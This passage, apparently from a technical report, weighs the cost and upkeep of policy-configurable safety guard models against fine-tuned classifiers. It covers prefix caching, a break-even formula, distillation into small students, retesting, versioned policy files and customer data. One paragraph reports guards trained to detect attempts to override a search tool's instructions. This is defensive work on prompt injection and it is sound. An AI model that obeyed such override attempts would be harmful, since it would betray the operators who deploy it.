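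The choice of general model also affects the cost. On SafePyramid, the benchmark of custom policies, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had average matching rates of about 52%, against 54% for GPT-5.5, at a much lower cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached almost 50% and was the cheapest of the ten general models. An operator should try several models on its own policy before deciding that context injection is too expensive.

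### The cost of sending the policy every time

Suppose a company checks 10 million messages a day, averaging 200 tokens each. A fine-tuned classifier that needs no policy text processes 10 million × 200 = 2 billion input tokens a day. A classifier with a 2,000-token policy in its prompt processes 10 million × 2,200 = 22 billion, or 11 times as many.

Prefix caching reduces this cost. The server stores the intermediate results the first time the model processes the policy and reuses them for later requests that begin with exactly the same text. The policy therefore has to come before the message, as it does in gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt format. Putting the current time at the top of the prompt would force the model to process everything after it again.

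Vercel's price listing, *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B*, shows one provider charging $0.08 per million input tokens, $0.04 per million cached tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to all four options. The calculations use assumed values of 400 tokens per message for reasoning, about what Sun and Zhang's model used, and one token for an answer from a guard without reasoning.

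| Daily cost | Policy | Messages | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in prompt, with reasoning | $1,600 | $160 | $1,200 | $2,960 |
| The same, with caching | $800 | $160 | $1,200 | $2,160 |
| Policy in prompt, with caching but no reasoning | $800 | $160 | $3 | $963 |
| Tuned classifier | $0 | $160 | $3 | $163 |

At these prices, caching halves the cost of the policy but lowers the total by only 27%, because reasoning then becomes the largest expense. A tuned classifier could also be smaller than the guard it replaces, and would then cost less than the table's estimate.

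A company that runs its own servers may gain more from caching. In Sun and Zhang's tests, caching cut the average delay for a fixed prompt of about 4,500 tokens from 4.90 seconds to 0.30. It helped less with retrieved notes, cutting the delay from 1.49 seconds to 0.58, because the notes change from one message to the next. The server could reuse only 40% of the prompt with retrieved notes, compared with 99.7% of the fixed prompt. The fixed prompt was faster with caching and wrongly flagged fewer acceptable messages (5.2% against 7.1%), but its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 82.1% for retrieval. When the number of retrieved notes rose from ten to 30, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the delay rose to 0.81 seconds.

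### A break-even rule

A tuned classifier saves money on every message but costs more each time the policy changes. Fine-tuning is cheaper overall when

N(a − b) > r(Lm + T)

- N is the number of cases in a period.
- a and b are the costs per case with context injection and with fine-tuning.
- r is the number of policy changes in the period.
- L is the number of new labels each change requires, and m is the price of a label.
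- T is the cost of training and testing after each change.

In the example, the guard with caching and reasoning costs about $0.0002 more per message than the tuned classifier, or $200 per million messages. If each policy change requires 5,000 labels at $1 each and $5,000 of training and testing, Lm + T is $10,000, and fine-tuning pays for itself after 10,000 / 0.0002 = 50 million messages per change.

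The company needs 50 million messages between policy changes, which is about 137,000 a day if the policy changes once a year and about 7.1 million a day if it changes weekly.

| Messages per day | Yearly saving per message × volume | Cheaper with one change a year ($10,000) | Cheaper with weekly changes ($520,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $7,300 | Context | Context |
| 1 million | $73,000 | Fine-tuning | Context |
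| 10 million | $730,000 | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

These results depend on the assumed prices, so an operator should substitute its own. T should include only the testing that fine-tuning requires beyond that for a prompt edit. A small operator may also have to pay for a graphics processor that sits idle most of the day, which raises b.

The rule also leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can easily exceed the cost of computing. If one method wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of messages, that is 10,000 a day at the highest volume in the table. At 20 cents each in customer support, those mistakes cost $2,000 a day, which cancels the whole saving from fine-tuning.

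Retraining for weekly policy changes also takes time. A company that needs four days to label data, train and test would enforce the old policy for more than half of each week, unless it used a guard with the new policy in its prompt in the meantime.

### Training a small classifier on a larger guard's labels

An organisation can lower the price of labels by having a policy-configurable guard produce them:

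1. The guard reads the policy and labels a sample of the organisation's traffic. No user is waiting, so it can take its time.
2. People check some of the labels, especially for borderline cases.
3. The organisation trains a small classifier on the labelled messages, without the policy text.
4. The small classifier handles live traffic and sends uncertain cases to the guard.
5. When the policy changes, the guard takes over live traffic and relabels the sample, and the organisation trains the classifier again.

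This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". If the guard's labels cost almost nothing and T is still $5,000, the break-even volume for weekly changes falls from 7.1 million messages a day to about 3.6 million. Having people check the labels would add back some of the labelling cost.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) measures a similar arrangement. The teacher, a production agent running on GPT-5.4-nano, approved or rejected cases, and the students learned from its recorded decisions. The table compares each model's decisions with human labels.

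| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 86.6% |
| Untuned 8B model | 70.5% |
| Tuned 4B model | 79.7% |
| Tuned 8B model | 88.8% |

The tuned 8B model was about seven times cheaper than the teacher and 2.5 times faster. It was also 2 points more accurate than the teacher, but this could be due to chance because the validation set has only 880 cases. There is no sign that it was worse than the teacher, and it was clearly much better than the untuned model. The 4B model was less suitable because 12% of its outputs were in an unusable format.

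The teacher cost $1.90 per 1,000 decisions with caching and $7.70 without, which implies roughly $0.27 for the tuned 8B student. If a policy change cost $10,000, as in the earlier example, the student would pay for itself after about 6.1 million decisions if the teacher used caching, or about 1.3 million if it didn't. An operator should therefore set up caching before deciding whether to train a student.

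A guard model with a fixed taxonomy can also be the teacher. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 8B to label text from 24 public datasets, then trains small classifiers that run without a graphics processor. These classifiers learn general harm categories, so an organisation with its own rules would need a teacher that can apply those rules.

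Students can also learn their teacher's mistakes, and unchecked labels can be very poor. Mazza and Levi (2026) tested this for the vendor Plurai in *BARRED*, using GPT-5-mini to write 1,000 training cases for each policy. One copy of the model argued for each case's intended label, and two others judged it. A case entered the training set only if both judges agreed with the label, and the generator revised or discarded the rest. In one test, accuracy was 85% with this check, 58% without it, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

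With the check, a tuned 14B model beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by 4 to 10 points on human-labelled tests of four policies. GPT-5-mini matched or slightly beat the tuned model on three of the four, so the main benefit of training was a cheaper model with about the same accuracy.

JPMorgan reports mixed results from training guards with generated data. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained 1B-parameter guards for two internal tools, using harmless queries from the tools' logs and violations written by a language model. For attempts to override a search tool's instructions, the tuned guard was 95% accurate on real queries, compared with 78% for a prompted GPT-5.2. For off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot, the tuned guard was 76% accurate and GPT-5.2 was 72% accurate, but a guard that never flagged anything would have scored 77%. The tuned guard's average F1 over the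 safe and unsafe classes was still higher than GPT-5.2's (0.66 against 0.45). Lakara and colleagues say that small guards are cheaper but give no cost figures.

### Retesting after a change

Editing a prompt takes minutes, but checking the edit takes longer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an operator that tests each combination of model and prompt on cases labelled by policy experts before using it. The operator repeats the test periodically with fresh cases because the policy, the content or the model may change. A company that rents a model from a provider needs these repeat tests even if it never edits its policy. A tuned classifier on the company's own servers changes only when the company retrains it, but its accuracy can still fall as users' messages change.

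Stored labels also need updating. *Our Own Jev* (2026) reports that labels for a collection of 148,000 sessions had drifted as the models, prompts and categories behind them changed. The large model that judged them cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, so relabelling the whole collection would cost around $930. That is affordable once, but it becomes a regular expense if an organisation trains a classifier on the labels and changes its policy often.

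A policy change can also mean relabelling a case library, as with Class-RAG. The CaseLaw system in *Case as Judge* (2026) finds similar past cases and reaches its verdict by taking a vote of their labels. Its test data includes 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change label under a revised policy. The researchers chose that proportion, but it illustrates how many cases an operator might have to find and relabel.

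### Tracing a verdict to a rule

If a customer complains about a blocked message, the operator needs to know which rule the guard applied. A guard with numbered rules in its prompt can return the rule's number with its verdict. This helps the operator sort complaints but, as LPG's citations showed, it doesn't prove how the guard decided. A classifier that returns only a score gives the operator less information, although it can be trained to name categories.

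With either method, the operator can record the model and policy versions used for each verdict. An operator that tunes a classifier should also record which labels went into training and which policy they followed. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a wrong verdict came from an outdated label or a mistake by the model.

IBM's Granite.Trust tools keep policies in files that help with this. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe a format that lawyers can read and software can process. The retail bank's rule might look like this, with the descriptive fields left out:

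```
risk_group: financial_advice
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
  - risk: investment_recommendation
    risk_id: 3.1
    short_reply_type: POLITE_REDIRECT
    exception: INVESTMENT_ADVICE
    policy:
      reply_cannot_contain:
        - a recommendation to buy, sell or hold a named security
      reply_may_contain:
        - an explanation of what an earnings report is
```

The licensed adviser could copy the file and forbid only recommendations that lack a disclosure. When a reply breaks the rule, the software raises the named exception, which the chatbot or another program can log and handle.

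A company can give the same policy file to IBM's Granite Guardian as context, or use it to generate prompts and acceptable replies for fine-tuning and testing. Baracaldo and colleagues say that the certification of IBM's development process required keeping versions, and that doing so also helped the team track which definitions each dataset was based on. However, their guide describes `policy_version` as the version of the file format, so a company would also need to keep a history of its edits to the rules.

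Organisations can also share policy files. ROOST hosts a library of "policy packs", including teen safety policies from OpenAI and a policy on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. It warns that the packs differ in structure and may not suit every guard. An organisation that adopts one still has to test it on its own traffic.

### Adapters and customer data

A company that provides guards to other organisations has to repeat this upkeep for every customer. Suppose it has 200 customers who each change their policy four times a year. With one LoRA adapter per customer, it needs 800 training runs a year. Replacing the base model requires another 200, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. With context injection, the provider stores 200 policy files and trains nothing, but it still has to test every policy when it replaces the base model.

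Fine-tuning may also require the provider to keep customers' messages for training, get permission to use them, and have a way to delete them. Generated data reduces the number of real messages needed but may not eliminate the need for them. JPMorgan's guards used 250 to 500 real queries each, whereas BARRED started from 10 to 30 unlabelled examples per policy, some of them invented.

Context injection avoids this problem if the prompt contains only rules and invented examples. A library of past cases reintroduces the problem because it may contain customers' messages. Sun and Zhang's system stores short, general notes about past mistakes instead of the original messages, which limits what a leak could reveal. The provider can also keep each customer's notes in a separate library and delete them when the customer leaves.
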